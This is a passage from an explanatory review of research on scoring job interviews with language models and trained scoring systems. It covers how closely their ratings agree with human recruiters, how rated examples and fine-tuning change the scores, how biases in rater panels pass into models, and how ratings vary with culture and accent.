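GPT-4's ratings of both traits were about as close to the human average as another trained rater's would have been. R² tends to be somewhat higher for raters who avoid extreme scores, which helps explain GPT-4's lead on conscientiousness, but the correlations support a similar conclusion. For interview performance, the published R² does not show whether a model is as good as another recruiter or much worse.

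### Shortlists, repeat scores and group differences

Zhang and colleagues also simulated shortlisting, which depends only on the order of the candidates. For a given number of places, they listed the candidates the recruiters scored highest and those the model scored highest, including anyone tied for the last place. With fewer than ten places, the two lists overlapped by less than 10%. The overlap passed 50% only when there were more than 200 places for the 685 candidates.

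These results are poor, but another recruiter would not have done much better. If scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a recruiter whose scores correlate at 0.47 with those of the first two would share about 13% of their top ten and about half of their top 200. Choosing at random would give about 1.5% and 29%. The models were probably somewhat worse than another recruiter, because they gave many candidates the same high score. Ties make the lists longer, which increases the overlap expected by chance.

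The ties are a practical problem because an employer with ten places cannot use a system that gives dozens of people the same top score. The researchers describe the models as "overly lenient recruiters", and the problem got worse when they left the job post out of the prompt.

GPT-4's interview scores were quite repeatable. Two scorings of the same transcripts correlated at 0.83, above the 0.80 that Zhang and colleagues cite as the recommended minimum for job selection. The correlations were lower for extraversion (0.79) and conscientiousness (0.61), and GPT-3.5 was less consistent than GPT-4 on all three measures.

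They also invited 145 of the participants to take the same interview again, 7 to 24 months later. GPT-4's interview scores from the two occasions had a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.59 for extraversion and 0.39 for conscientiousness. The 0.85 is slightly higher than the correlation between two scorings of one transcript, which is odd because people give different answers the second time. With only 145 people, chance could explain that difference, but 0.85 is also far above the 0.44 that Huffcutt and colleagues found for human interviewers who met the same candidate separately. GPT-4's scores may reflect stable features of how people talk, such as their vocabulary or the length of their answers, but the study did not test this. A score can also be stable without measuring how well somebody would do the job.

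The study compares groups only on the personality ratings. The trained human raters and GPT-4 both scored women 0.31 standard deviations higher than men on extraversion, although the gap in the participants' own questionnaire answers was only 0.10. On conscientiousness, women scored higher by 0.48 with the human raters, 0.40 with GPT-4 and 0.42 on the questionnaires. GPT-4 largely reproduced the human pattern without training on these raters' scores.

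Attractiveness was less strongly correlated with GPT-4's extraversion scores (0.12) than with the human raters' (0.25). GPT-4 was not shown the candidates' faces. The correlation with questionnaire scores was also 0.12, so some of the link may reflect a real difference in extraversion. Zhang and colleagues did not compare candidates by nationality, ethnicity or first language, and they did not compare any groups on the interview scores that an employer would use.

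### Second-language speakers and three HR managers

In *Towards Smarter Hiring*, Maity, Deroy and Sarkar (2025) had people and models score the same text, so both had the same evidence. Their dataset, HURIT, contains 3,890 transcripts from Taplingua, a company that helps students prepare for job interviews. The speakers were from Asia and spoke English as a second language. Each transcript answers one of four questions, which asked speakers about themselves, their strengths and weaknesses, their hobbies, or what they would discuss with the company's CEO. The answers are short, averaging around 70 words.

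Three HR managers hired through the freelance platform Upwork scored every transcript from 0 to 5 on six qualities. Nine models did the same, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of Meta's Llama 2. Hireability was not one of the six qualities. Nobody heard the speaker, so fluency here describes how smoothly the transcript reads, and speech recognition errors may count against the candidate.

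The results for GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the nine, were as follows.

| Quality | Managers' average | GPT-4 Turbo's average | Kendall's tau | Managers' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 2.16 | 2.44 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Coherence | 2.31 | 1.98 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Tone and politeness | 3.35 | 3.38 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Relevance | 2.52 | 2.79 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Conciseness | 2.36 | 2.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
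| Grammar | 2.35 | 2.17 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

Maity and colleagues describe the evaluations from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as "comparable" to those of human experts. This is fair for the averages. GPT-4 Turbo's averages were all within 0.33 points of the managers', while the weakest model, text-ada-001, gave an average of 3.84 for fluency, nearly 1.7 points above the managers' average.

The ranking is much worse. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.19 means that GPT-4 Turbo put about 60% of pairs in the same order as the managers, compared with 50% by chance. Even for tone, its best result, the share was only 72%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's tau for fluency was 0.08, or 54% of pairs, although its average was almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. The paper calls a tau above 0.2 "moderate" and one above 0.3 "strong". These thresholds seem low for a score that might decide who gets a second interview.

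The managers agreed with each other fairly well. Maity and colleagues measured this with Fleiss's kappa, which allows more than two raters and gives no credit for near misses, so we can compare it only roughly with tau. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.21 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.32. Two managers with a kappa of 0.52 probably have a correlation at least that high, since most disagreements on a scale like this are by a single point.

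GPT-4 Turbo probably disagreed with the managers much more than they disagreed with each other on fluency, coherence and grammar. The gap looks smaller on relevance and conciseness. On tone, the tau of 0.44 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64, so the model may have agreed with the managers as well as another manager would. "Comparable" therefore describes the results for tone and the averages reasonably well, but it is misleading for individual candidates' scores on most of the other qualities.

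Even the averages agree less closely when each question is considered separately. GPT-4 Turbo scored fluency 0.79 points higher than the managers did on the strengths and weaknesses question, but 0.73 points lower on the question about the CEO. These errors partly cancel out in the overall average, but they would matter a lot in interviews like those of Rao and colleagues, where candidates got different questions at random, because some candidates would be scored more leniently by chance. The errors may also have lowered tau, which was calculated across all four questions together. GPT-4 Turbo may therefore rank answers to the same question better than the table suggests, but the paper doesn't report tau for each question.

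The researchers also asked people and models to list the errors in each answer and suggest improvements. The managers pointed to particular repetitions, wrong verb forms and abrupt changes of subject, and often rewrote the sentence. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly made general remarks. GPT-4 Turbo gave more examples but still missed many errors, except on tone, where it was nearly as good as the managers. The researchers read sample evaluations but did not count the errors found and missed, so this is weaker evidence than the scores. It is consistent with them, though, because a model that overlooks the places where an answer becomes incoherent will also have trouble ranking answers by coherence.

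Maity and colleagues recommend having a person check the results. They also tried a separate prompt for each quality, but this did not consistently improve the scores.

### Live interviews and typed ones

A later model, Meta's Llama 3.1, did better when it and the human raters worked from the same typed answers. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues had the model rate the Big Five personality traits from answers to 15 questions about behaviour at work. The prompt contained the question, the answer and the anchored five-point scale that the human raters used.

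The researchers had three groups of participants. In Switzerland, 203 working adults had a half-hour practice interview with two trained interviewers, who also rated them. Whisper transcribed the recordings and translated them from Swiss German into English, and bilingual speakers checked the results. In the US, 130 students and 88 working adults typed their answers to a chatbot, and three raters scored the text.

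Llama's scores had an average correlation with the human ratings of 0.48 in the Swiss interviews, 0.68 among the US students and 0.73 among the US workers. The reliability of the human averages was similar in all three groups, at 0.78, 0.85 and 0.84, so noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the difference. By the same reasoning as for the recruiters, one more human rater would have correlated with those averages at about 0.71 in Switzerland, 0.75 for the students and 0.73 for the workers. These estimates are approximate because the reliabilities are for single questions and Llama's correlations are for whole traits. Still, Llama came close to another human rater on typed answers but fell well short on live interviews.

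This result does not establish a cultural difference between Swiss and American candidates, because the interviews also differed in ways that the study cannot separate from country or from each other. The Swiss interviewers saw and heard the candidates, while Llama had only a translated transcript. The Swiss answers were also much longer, at 166 words per question against 48 in the chatbot interviews.

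Despite high agreement on each trait, Sylvara and colleagues found that the scores from the chatbot interviews did not separate the five traits well. Raters who give an articulate candidate high marks for everything can agree with each other without showing much about that candidate's conscientiousness in particular.

A better prompt may bring a model's ratings somewhat closer to those of people. *Personality Auto-Scoring with Large Language Models Using a Realistic Accuracy Model* describes a prompt built on a theory of how people judge personality from behaviour. In job-focused interviews with 218 people, the same number as in the two chatbot groups above, the model's ratings agreed better with human ratings under this prompt than under a plain zero-shot prompt. With 303 people who talked about their lives in general, the two prompts did about equally well. The passages the model picked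 out as evidence overlapped only moderately with those people had marked, so the model and people may base similar scores on different parts of an answer.

### Models that receive sound and video

If the missing sound and picture explain part of the gap, ratings from a model that receives them should agree more closely with ratings from people who watched the interview. Researchers have started to test this, but mainly with personality ratings.

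In *EMMR*, Hu, Zong and colleagues (2026) used multimodal models, which accept images and audio as well as text, without training them on the task. The model first describes signs of emotion in the candidate's face and voice, such as raised eyebrows or a rising tone. Google's Gemma 2 then removes duplicates and vague guesses like "might be nervous". Finally, the multimodal model scores the candidate's personality using these descriptions and the answers. On two sets of recorded interviews, this gave smaller errors and higher correlations than the methods Hu and colleagues compared it with. The benefit depended on the quality of the descriptions, presumably because errors such as mistaking concentration for anger carry over into the score.

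Adding sound and video to the text may help only a little. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *AVI-Personality*, recorded 646 people in the US who answered six questions for another mock traineeship. In their personality tests, methods that used only the text did well, and those that combined text, sound and picture did only modestly better. One likely reason is that questions such as how someone usually behaves in a new team get people to describe their personality in words. An overall impression such as hireability could depend more on voice and appearance, so this result may not apply to it.

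The *AVI-Personality* recordings come with recruiters' ratings of interview performance, so researchers could use them to test current multimodal models directly. *Listening to the Unspoken* (2025) used similar data, with hireability scores averaged over five raters for 644 people, but it trained its models on those scores. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, on interview answers but had no human ratings of the same answers. The newest text models may not share GPT-4's weaknesses, but there is little direct evidence that they agree with interviewers on whom to hire.

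### Mock candidates and too few raters

All the human comparisons above used practice or mock interviews, with no job at stake. Zhang and colleagues removed 42 people whom raters had flagged for problems such as not taking the interview seriously. Real applicants prepare more, and an employer has usually screened them first, so agreement may well be lower for them. Agreement in a mock interview is therefore best treated as a reason to run a trial with real applicants.

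The number of raters is a bigger problem than the number of candidates. With 685 candidates, a correlation is already quite precise, but adding more would not make the average of two recruiters' ratings any more reliable. If one recruiter's ratings have a reliability of 0.39, each candidate would need seven recruiters for the average to reach 0.80. This is expensive, but a study could do it for a random sample of about a hundred candidates.

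Two recruiters per candidate are also too few for the test by Calderon and colleagues, which needs at least three people to rate the same items. HURIT meets that requirement because all three managers scored every transcript. Anyone with the managers' individual scores could check whether GPT-4 Turbo, or a current model, would pass as a replacement for one of them. The result would apply only to short practice answers from Asian students, and only to qualities such as grammar and tone.

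A second group of recruiters who read only the transcripts would help show how much of the gap comes from the model's lack of video. If the model agreed with these readers as well as they agreed with each other, but less with the recruiters who watched the video, the missing sound and picture would probably be the cause. If it disagreed with both groups, the problem would be in how the model rates the transcripts.

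## Models trained on human ratings or shown rated examples

Language models that haven't been given human ratings often score candidates more leniently than human raters do, or rank them differently. Developers can try to correct this by fitting a scoring model to rated interviews, training an existing LLM further on them (fine-tuning), or putting rated examples in the prompt. Each method can bring scores closer to the human ones, but some of the improvement may come from matching the raters' overall strictness, and the model can also learn the raters' prejudices.

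### Fitting a scoring model to rated interviews

The best-documented commercial models come from HireVue, a US company that sells recorded video interviews, and predate the use of chatbots as raters. Liff, Mondragon and colleagues describe them in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*. Four of the five researchers worked at HireVue.

The researchers started with 15 competencies, such as adaptability and problem solving, and wrote 216 descriptions of weak, middling and strong behaviour for the rating scales. For each competency, they collected roughly 2,400 answers from real applicants to about seven questions and trained people to rate them. They used each interview for only one competency, so a rater's impression of one answer could not influence the rating of another.

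Software then turned each transcript into numbers. Some were word counts, and others came from BERT, an early language model that represents a word differently depending on the words around it. The team left out voice and facial expression, partly because earlier research had found larger group differences in models that used non-verbal behaviour.

The scoring model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Ridge regression, one of the methods the team tried, chooses the weights that minimise

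Σ(*h*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)² + λΣ*w*ⱼ²,

where *h*ᵢ is the human rating of answer *i*, *m*ᵢ is the model's score and the *w*ⱼ are the weights. The second term penalises large weights, which stops the model from relying heavily on a word that happened to appear in a few highly rated answers. HireVue's developers added another penalty for differences in average score between demographic groups.

A model given thousands of numbers per answer can fit its training data well and still predict poorly for new people. The team therefore used ten-fold cross-validation, fitting the model on nine tenths of the answers, testing it on the rest, and repeating this until every tenth had served as the test. In *Predicting and explaining assessment center judgments*, Grunenberg, Stachl and colleagues modelled assessors' judgements of 199 people in a real medical-school selection and found that results on the data used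 for fitting were too optimistic.

HireVue's scores correlated at 0.66 on average with human ratings of the same competency. When applicants took a second interview, about six weeks later on average, their new scores correlated at 0.72 with their first scores. However, scores for two different competencies correlated at 0.58, not far below the 0.72 for the same competency measured twice. Much of each score therefore probably reflects a general impression of how well the applicant answers.

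Liff and colleagues also compared the scores with job outcomes at five organisations, including customer satisfaction for call-centre staff and supervisors' ratings of maintenance workers. The average correlation was 0.24. If both measures follow a normal distribution, about 58% of candidates in the top half on the interview score would also be in the top half on the job outcome, compared with 50% by chance.

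The quality of the human ratings matters as much as the fitting method. *Automatic scoring of speeded interpersonal assessment center exercises via machine learning* (Hickman, Herde and colleagues, 2023) found that models agreed better with assessors in exercises where the assessors agreed better with each other. A program that learns nothing from ratings can do much worse. *Examining Personality Assessment in Asynchronous Video Interviews (AVIs)* (Cronje, 2025) scored 161 mock interviews by counting words from fixed lists for each personality trait, and these scores correlated at only 0.29 with those of trained raters. The 0.66 and 0.29 correlations come from different ratings and interviews, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of the benefit of training.

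### Scoring leaders' written answers

Pieter Bronkhorst and Jurgen Becker applied similar methods to senior hiring. *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection* (2026), published in *Consulting Psychology Journal*, is about assessment centres, where candidates work through simulated business problems. It covers written answers, not interviews. Dolan (2026) reports in *Can an algorithm judge a future leader?* that Bronkhorst also works at Evalex Talent Solutions, an assessment firm.

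The researchers ran a program over 33 million words from about 15,000 leaders to find groups of words that tend to occur together, rather than starting with a list of competencies. The program produced 38 themes. According to Dolan, psychologists then interpreted these themes as competencies, such as strategic thinking, and experts labelled examples to train the model to recognise each one.

Bronkhorst and Becker tested the model on three further samples. Its scores correlated with the human assessors' scores at 0.63 to 0.73. The lowest correlation, 0.63, comes from the largest test Dolan describes, which had 1,168 applicants at 52 organisations and three very experienced assessors. This agreement is about the same as HireVue's.

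The scores also correlated at 0.51 to 0.54 with outcomes that Dolan describes as career progression. These correlations are more than twice HireVue's 0.24, but the jobs and outcomes were different, and at least one sample was small (80 leaders at a manufacturing company). With 80 people, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.33 to 0.66. The leaders were existing staff in a talent audit, so some of their career progress may have come before the assessment, which would make this weaker evidence about new applicants.

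Bronkhorst and Becker suggest that the model could augment or replace a human assessor, and cite accuracy and recall of 0.91. According to Dolan, the recall figure measures how many of the relevant passages the model found, which is a different task from scoring candidates correctly. Bronkhorst and Becker also consider it an advantage that the model used more of the scale than the assessors did. A wider spread helps only if it reflects real differences between candidates, because random error also spreads scores out.

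### Fine-tuning an LLM

HireVue's models learn what a good answer looks like almost entirely from the rated answers, whereas fine-tuning only has to adjust an LLM that has already learned a great deal about language.

Changing all of an LLM's billions of weights is expensive and can make it memorise a small set of interviews. Many developers therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original table of weights *W* and adds a small correction:

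*W*(new) = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the correction has only 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. During training, the model predicts a score from each transcript, and the software compares it with the human rating and adjusts *A* and *B* slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the rated interviews, the developers test the model on candidates who were not in the training data.

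PersonalityLLM (Tianyi Zhang and others, 2026) uses LoRA to score personality from recorded interviews. It first makes a coarse estimate, then refines it to an exact score within the range of ratings for each trait. Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs* that this improved prediction by 16.6% on one set of interviews and 37.9% on another. They note that the main practical drawback is that an employer who changes the interview needs new human ratings and another round of training.

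### Rated examples and more detailed rubrics

Putting rated examples in the prompt avoids training. Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, tested how much the examples help with answers from aspiring school principals in Tennessee. In a structured interview, 124 of them explained how they would find and hire effective teachers. In a written exercise, 188 chose between a teacher with strong results but complaints from parents and a popular teacher with weaker results.

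The researchers first wrote a rubric and had several people score the answers with it. They set aside a quarter of the answers to refine the prompts. Six LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then scored the rest ten times each with three versions of the prompt. The simplest version contained definitions and scoring instructions. Another added rated examples, and the most detailed also included a step-by-step explanation of why each example deserved its score.

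On the written answers, adding examples raised the ICC between the model and the average human score by an average of 0.07. Adding both examples and explanations raised it by 0.10. The interviews showed the same pattern. Weaker models such as Amazon's Nova Lite gained the most, while GPT-5 gained 0.03 to 0.06 and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.00 to 0.03. Examples may therefore add little when the model is strong and the rubric is clear.

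Agreement was also higher when the models scored concrete matters, such as which candidate the person preferred, than when they scored how convincing the reasoning was. Hireability is closer to the second kind of judgement. The models also rated what people said about hiring teachers, not whether the speakers themselves should be hired.

Scores from the strongest models often agreed more closely with the human average than the human scorers agreed with each other. This comparison favors the models, because another human scorer would also agree more closely with the average than with a single colleague. Each model score was also an average over ten runs, which gave the models a further advantage.

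### Borrowing examples from a different interview

An employer with a new set of questions has no rated answers to put in the prompt. Shan and colleagues tested whether rated answers from another interview could be used instead. They took two collections of recorded interviews with different questions, OPVA and AVI-6, and had LLMs score the candidates in each, using rated candidates from the other as examples. The LLMs scored personality traits, not hireability.

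Their procedure first turns each recording into text, including descriptions of the candidate's voice and visible behaviour. An LLM then rewrites the rated candidates' material to fit the new interview's format, while their human ratings stay the same. The software discards a rewritten record if parts are missing or the text reveals the score.

Next, another LLM summarises the signs of high and low levels of each trait, both for the rated candidates and for the new one. The software converts these summaries into lists of numbers and finds the 50 rated candidates most similar to the new one. It picks the closest match as the first example. It then repeatedly adds the candidate whose personality ratings are furthest from those of the nearest example already chosen, until there are five. This gives the models examples of similar behaviour with a range of ratings.

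Three small LLMs, from Alibaba, Meta and Google, read the trait definitions, the five rated examples and the new candidate's material. Each gives scores from 1 to 5, and the software averages them. The table shows the mean squared error, the average squared difference from the human ratings.

| Method | AVI-6 candidates, examples from OPVA | OPVA candidates, examples from AVI-6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without examples | 0.646 | 0.252 |
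| Three small LLMs without examples | 0.405 | 0.199 |
| Average rating of the five chosen examples, no LLM | 0.291 | 0.379 |
| Three LLMs, examples not adapted to the new interview | 0.364 | 0.424 |
| Three LLMs, five most similar examples | 0.284 | 0.175 |
| Full method | 0.228 | 0.165 |

The full method reduced the error by 43.8% in one direction and 17.0% in the other, compared with the same three LLMs without examples. It also did much better than copying the examples' ratings, so the LLMs did more than repeat the scores of similar people.

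Poorly matched examples can make a model's scores less accurate. When the researchers skipped the adaptation step, the error for OPVA candidates was more than twice as high as with no examples. An employer who pastes a few rated answers from an old interview into a new prompt could have the same problem. The benefit of examples also varied by trait. On extraversion in AVI-6, a larger model from Alibaba without any examples beat the full method.

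### How much of the gain is a change in level

Mean squared error has the same weakness as R² on raw predictions, because it mixes a model's ranking of candidates with its general strictness:

mean squared error = (*m̄* − *h̄*)² + variance of (*m* − *h*).

The larger of the two improvements reduced the error by 0.177. If the LLMs without examples had scored everybody 0.42 points too high on each trait, subtracting 0.42 from every score would have produced the same improvement without changing the candidates' ranking. Shan and colleagues report errors but not correlations with the human ratings, so it is unclear how much the ranking improved. The gains were largest on honesty, agreeableness and conscientiousness, which all sound like virtues, and smallest on extraversion. This pattern would fit a correction of over-generous scores but doesn't prove that one occurred.

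Their comparison also lacks a baseline that gives every candidate the average human rating. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier study with recruiters, the human ratings of conscientiousness had a standard deviation of 0.42, so this baseline would have had an error of about 0.18. The full method's errors for conscientiousness were 0.158 in one direction and 0.284 in the other. The interviews may differ too much for a direct comparison, but a small error can mean that the human ratings hardly varied.

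Fitted models benefit from the same effect, because minimising squared error makes their average score roughly match the average human rating. Their R² can therefore be well above that of an untrained model that ranks the candidates equally well.

Adjusting a model's scores to match the human average takes far fewer ratings than training the model. If the differences between model and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, 50 rated candidates are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.17 points. Developers who want to show that training or examples have improved a model's judgement should therefore compare it with an untrained model whose scores have been adjusted this way, or report how well both models rank the candidates.

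### Copying the panel's prejudices

Training reduces one kind of human error and preserves another. Suppose a panel scores members of one group δ points lower than equally good candidates from other groups. Each human rating is then

*h* = *t* − δ*g* + *e*,

where *t* is the fair score, *g* is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and *e* is random error. A model that predicts these ratings as accurately as possible from a transcript *x* will give the score

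E[*h* | *x*] = E[*t* | *x*] − δ × P(*g* = 1 | *x*).

The random error averages out, so the model can be more consistent than any one panel member. But the prejudice remains, in proportion to how clearly the candidate's words indicate group membership. If δ is half a point and the transcript makes membership 90% likely, the candidate loses 0.45 points. A candidate outside the group who talks the same way loses just as much.

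Deleting names does not prevent this, because word choice can also reveal a person's group. Liff and colleagues cite research that identified people's age, gender, ethnicity and education from the words they used, and they accept that errors in the human ratings pass into the model. Rated examples in a prompt can also pass on errors, on a smaller scale. Five examples from a harsh panel may make the model rate harshly, and if the panel marked one group down, the model may learn to do so too.

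There is also evidence that developers can limit the problem. With HireVue's penalty on group differences, no group that Liff and colleagues compared scored more than 0.14 standard deviations below its reference group. The penalty usually lowers agreement with the human ratings. If the panel was prejudiced, losing that agreement is an improvement, so the model with the highest correlation may not be the best choice. However, the penalty reduces group differences in scores whether they come from prejudice or from real differences in performance.

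Rubin and Grissom checked whether their LLMs scored people differently by sex or race beyond any difference in the human scores, and generally found small effects that were not statistically significant. The evidence on race is weak because around 87% of the participants were White, which leaves only about a dozen non-White people in the interview test data. The researchers also warn that models may reproduce human biases at the same rate, which their comparison could not detect.

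### New questions, jobs and countries

A model may also learn patterns specific to one interview. If the training question is about leadership, words like "captain" may go with high ratings, but they would predict little in answers about handling a complaint. Some vendors nevertheless let clients write new questions for models trained on old ones.

Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, collected three sets of mock interviews with 1,073 people in total, mostly students, using different questions in each set. Models trained on observers' personality ratings in one set also agreed with observers' ratings in the others and predicted academic outcomes, but evidence of their reliability was mixed. Models trained on how people described their own personality showed little reliability or validity, presumably because people describing themselves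 draw on much that never appears in the video, whereas observers judge the same behaviour that the model receives.

HireVue trained on several questions per competency, using answers from applicants for many kinds of job. The correlation of 0.24 with outcomes at five organisations suggests that this general training has some value for particular employers and roles. Liff and colleagues acknowledge that a separate model for each job might have agreed more closely with human raters, but few employers have enough rated interviews to build one.

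There is much less evidence on how well these models work in new countries. HireVue's training and test data all came from the United States, so they cannot show whether the models would agree with raters in India or Brazil, who may reward different answers. According to Dolan, the leadership model was trained on data from people in 38 countries, but the pooled correlation of 0.63 could combine good agreement in some of them with poor agreement in others. An employer moving a trained model to another country would need local raters to score a new sample there, and would need to check separately whether the model matches their ranking of candidates and their average score.

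## How human interviewers' ratings vary across cultures

Raters in one country may score a recorded interview differently from raters in another. Two panels can each be very reliable and still disagree about the same candidates, because averaging ratings does not remove a preference that a whole panel shares.

### Self-promotion and modesty

In *Self-promoting and modest job applicants in different cultures*, Schmid Mast, Frauendorfer and Popovic (2011) showed a video of either a self-promoting or a modest applicant to 44 recruiters in Switzerland and 40 in Canada, all native French speakers. They asked the recruiters how willing they would be to hire the applicant. The Canadians were more willing to hire the self-promoting applicant than the modest one, and more willing than the Swiss to hire the self-promoting applicant.

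This does not mean that the Swiss preferred the modest applicant. Canadians may also score more generously in general, which could explain part of the gap between the countries, but not why the Canadians favoured one applicant over the other. Each combination of country and video had only about 21 recruiters, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 0.6 standard deviations.

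Schmid Mast and colleagues also found one reason for the effect. Recruiters saw self-promoting applicants as more competent, so a modest applicant can be rated lower on ability as well as charm. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the applicants in the videos were answering the kind of behavioural questions that experts recommend, so these questions did not remove the difference.

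In *Self-presentation style in job interviews* (2013), Paulhus, Westlake and colleagues had 222 raters evaluate videos of applicants who were of European or East Asian heritage and high or low in narcissism. European-heritage narcissists got the best ratings. Narcissists gained mainly from praising themselves often, while European-heritage applicants gained from "active ingratiation", which includes laughing, joking and engaging with the interviewer.

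In the University of British Columbia statement *Job interviews reward narcissists, punish applicants from modest cultures*, Paulhus calls the result an indirect cultural bias. Raters who like a style that fewer East Asian applicants use can mark these applicants down without disliking them.

Using expert interviewers may not help, because in a separate experiment with 72 people playing applicants, those low in narcissism tended to promote themselves less when they expected an expert interviewer, while narcissists tended to promote themselves more.

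### Excitement and calm

Interviewers also differ in the emotions they want to see. *Should Job Applicants Be Excited or Calm?* (Bencharit, Ho and colleagues, 2018) compared European Americans with Hong Kong Chinese, first as applicants and then as employers.

In one of the applicant studies, 174 people, including a group of Asian Americans, submitted written applications for internships and recorded a one-minute introduction, all in English. When rating how much they wanted to convey excitement and similar states, European Americans averaged 3.70 and Hong Kong Chinese averaged 3.34. For calm, the averages were 2.71 and 3.02. These gaps are modest, and both groups wanted to seem excited more than calm.

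In their writing, European Americans also used words for excited states about 1.8 times as often as Hong Kong Chinese did. They smiled broadly more often in their videos, although the overall pattern for smiles fell just short of statistical significance. Applicants kept much the same style whether the internship was in the US or China, so people may not adapt to an employer's culture even when they know where the job is.

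Bencharit and colleagues then asked 125 MBAs to consider an excited and a calm applicant for a hypothetical internship. European Americans were more likely than Hong Kong Chinese to favour the excited applicant, partly because they valued excitement more. In another experiment, 300 employees of a US company also favoured the excited applicant. An applicant who stays calm, as Chinese career websites advise, could therefore make a weaker impression on an American interviewer.

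### Why country labels are too simple

These experiments compare a few rich places, and none compares interviewers in India or Africa with those elsewhere. In *Cross-Cultural Interview Practices*, a white paper for the US-based Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, Bourdage, Derous and colleagues (2021) review research from several regions and note that most African studies come from a few countries. Applicants in Ghana and South Africa may use tactics that emphasise humility, social harmony and compassion.

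Applicants can value humility and still try hard to impress interviewers. *Personal values and intended self-presentation during job interviews* (2011) surveyed 1,474 students and found that those in Ghana and Turkey planned to manage the interviewer's impression more than those in Germany and Norway. *Intended Self-Presentation Tactics in Job Interviews*, a survey of 3,509 students in ten countries, found that students placed more importance on self-presentation tactics in countries with larger income gaps. Economic pressure may therefore explain some of the apparent cultural differences. Both surveys asked students about their intentions and did not test what local interviewers reward.

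Interview behavior also varies within regions. Bourdage and colleagues report that applicants with a Japanese background seem to prefer a confident style, while those with a Chinese background seem to prefer a modest one. They also warn that Indigenous Australians may use long silences or avoid eye contact as a sign of respect, which an interviewer could mistake for not understanding the question.

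Raters from the same country can also disagree about an applicant's style. In Derous's *Ethnic Minorities' Impression Management in the Interview* (2017), 163 Flemish raters each watched one of three versions of a structured interview with an applicant of Arab/Moroccan descent. The same actor played the applicant in all three and spoke Flemish without a foreign accent. The applicant took credit for successes in one version, voiced opinions the interviewer was likely to share in another, and did neither in the third.

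The average suitability ratings were 3.93, 4.10 and 4.00 out of 5, and did not differ significantly. But raters who more strongly favoured some social groups dominating others scored the candidate lower when he claimed credit than when he voiced agreeable opinions. Raters who rejected such dominance scored him higher when he claimed credit. Raters who considered themselves proficient interviewers also gave lower scores for claiming credit.

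Derous chose the two tactics because Arab/Moroccan people seemed to prefer the first and Flemish people the second. The evidence for this cultural difference is weak because it comes from focus groups and a survey of only 32 people, but the disagreement among the raters doesn't depend on whether the difference is real.

### Accents

There is much more evidence on accents. Spence, Hornsey and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?*, combined 139 results from 4,576 people and found that candidates with a non-standard accent were rated 0.47 standard deviations less hireable. Maindidze, Randall and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews*, found a gap of 0.46. Schulte, Basch and colleagues (2024), in *Do ethnic, migration-based, and regional language varieties put applicants at a disadvantage?*, found gaps of 0.51 for hireability, 0.70 for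 competence and only 0.17 for warmth. The three analyses probably share many experiments, so they are not independent confirmations.

A gap of 0.47 is large enough to change many decisions. If ratings follow a normal distribution and the pass mark is set so that half of the candidates with a standard accent pass, only 32% of those with a non-standard accent pass.

The effect may be smaller in a real applicant pool, though. The experiments usually compare answers with the same content, which makes them good evidence of bias but also means that most of the spread in ratings comes from differences between raters. Real applicants also differ in quality, which increases the spread, so a penalty of the same number of points would be fewer standard deviations and would change fewer decisions.

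Spence and colleagues consider two explanations for the bias against accented candidates. Raters may worry that an accent will interfere with the work, or they may see the speaker as an outsider and value the person less. The first explanation fits their finding that the bias was stronger for jobs that require a lot of communication. However, Maindidze and colleagues found no significant effect of a job's speaking requirements. Both analyses found that the bias was stronger against women and did not vary significantly with how easy the candidates were to understand. Maindidze and colleagues also found that it was strongest where interviewers stereotyped accented speakers as less competent. Prejudice therefore seems to explain at least part of the gap.

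The two explanations may also work together. In *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency*, Teló, O'Brien and Trofimovich (2026) reanalysed ratings from 192 listeners and found that the link between how easy speakers were to understand and how employable they were rated depended on what listeners believed about accents.

There is little sign that raters with an accent of their own are fairer. Schulte and colleagues found only limited support for an effect of the raters' own speech or background. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* (2024), there was also no evidence that HR professionals were less biased than other people. All the experiments in that analysis treated standard English or German as the norm.

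In the *To hire or not to hire* experiment, 391 Turkish-speaking university students assessed candidates for tutoring jobs. They rated speakers with an American accent as more competent than speakers with a Turkish accent and preferred them as tutors of both English and maths. Familiarity with an accent may help candidates in some settings. In *Investigating a shared-dialect effect between raters and candidates in English speaking tests*, one Cantonese-speaking and one Mandarin-speaking rater reported being more tolerant of accents they knew. But the study had only fourteen raters, and they were marking a language test rather than choosing whom to hire.

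### Ethnic group differences and interview structure

Rating gaps between ethnic groups in ordinary interviews are smaller than the accent gap. Levashina and colleagues cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Huffcutt and Roth, who combined 31 studies and found that Black applicants scored 0.25 standard deviations below White applicants and Hispanic applicants 0.26 below. The gaps averaged 0.32 in interviews with little structure and 0.23 in highly structured ones. They were 0.10 when interviewers asked about past behaviour and 0.20 when they asked about hypothetical situations. Unlike the accent experiments, these studies do not hold the answers constant, so the gaps may reflect both bias and real differences in performance.

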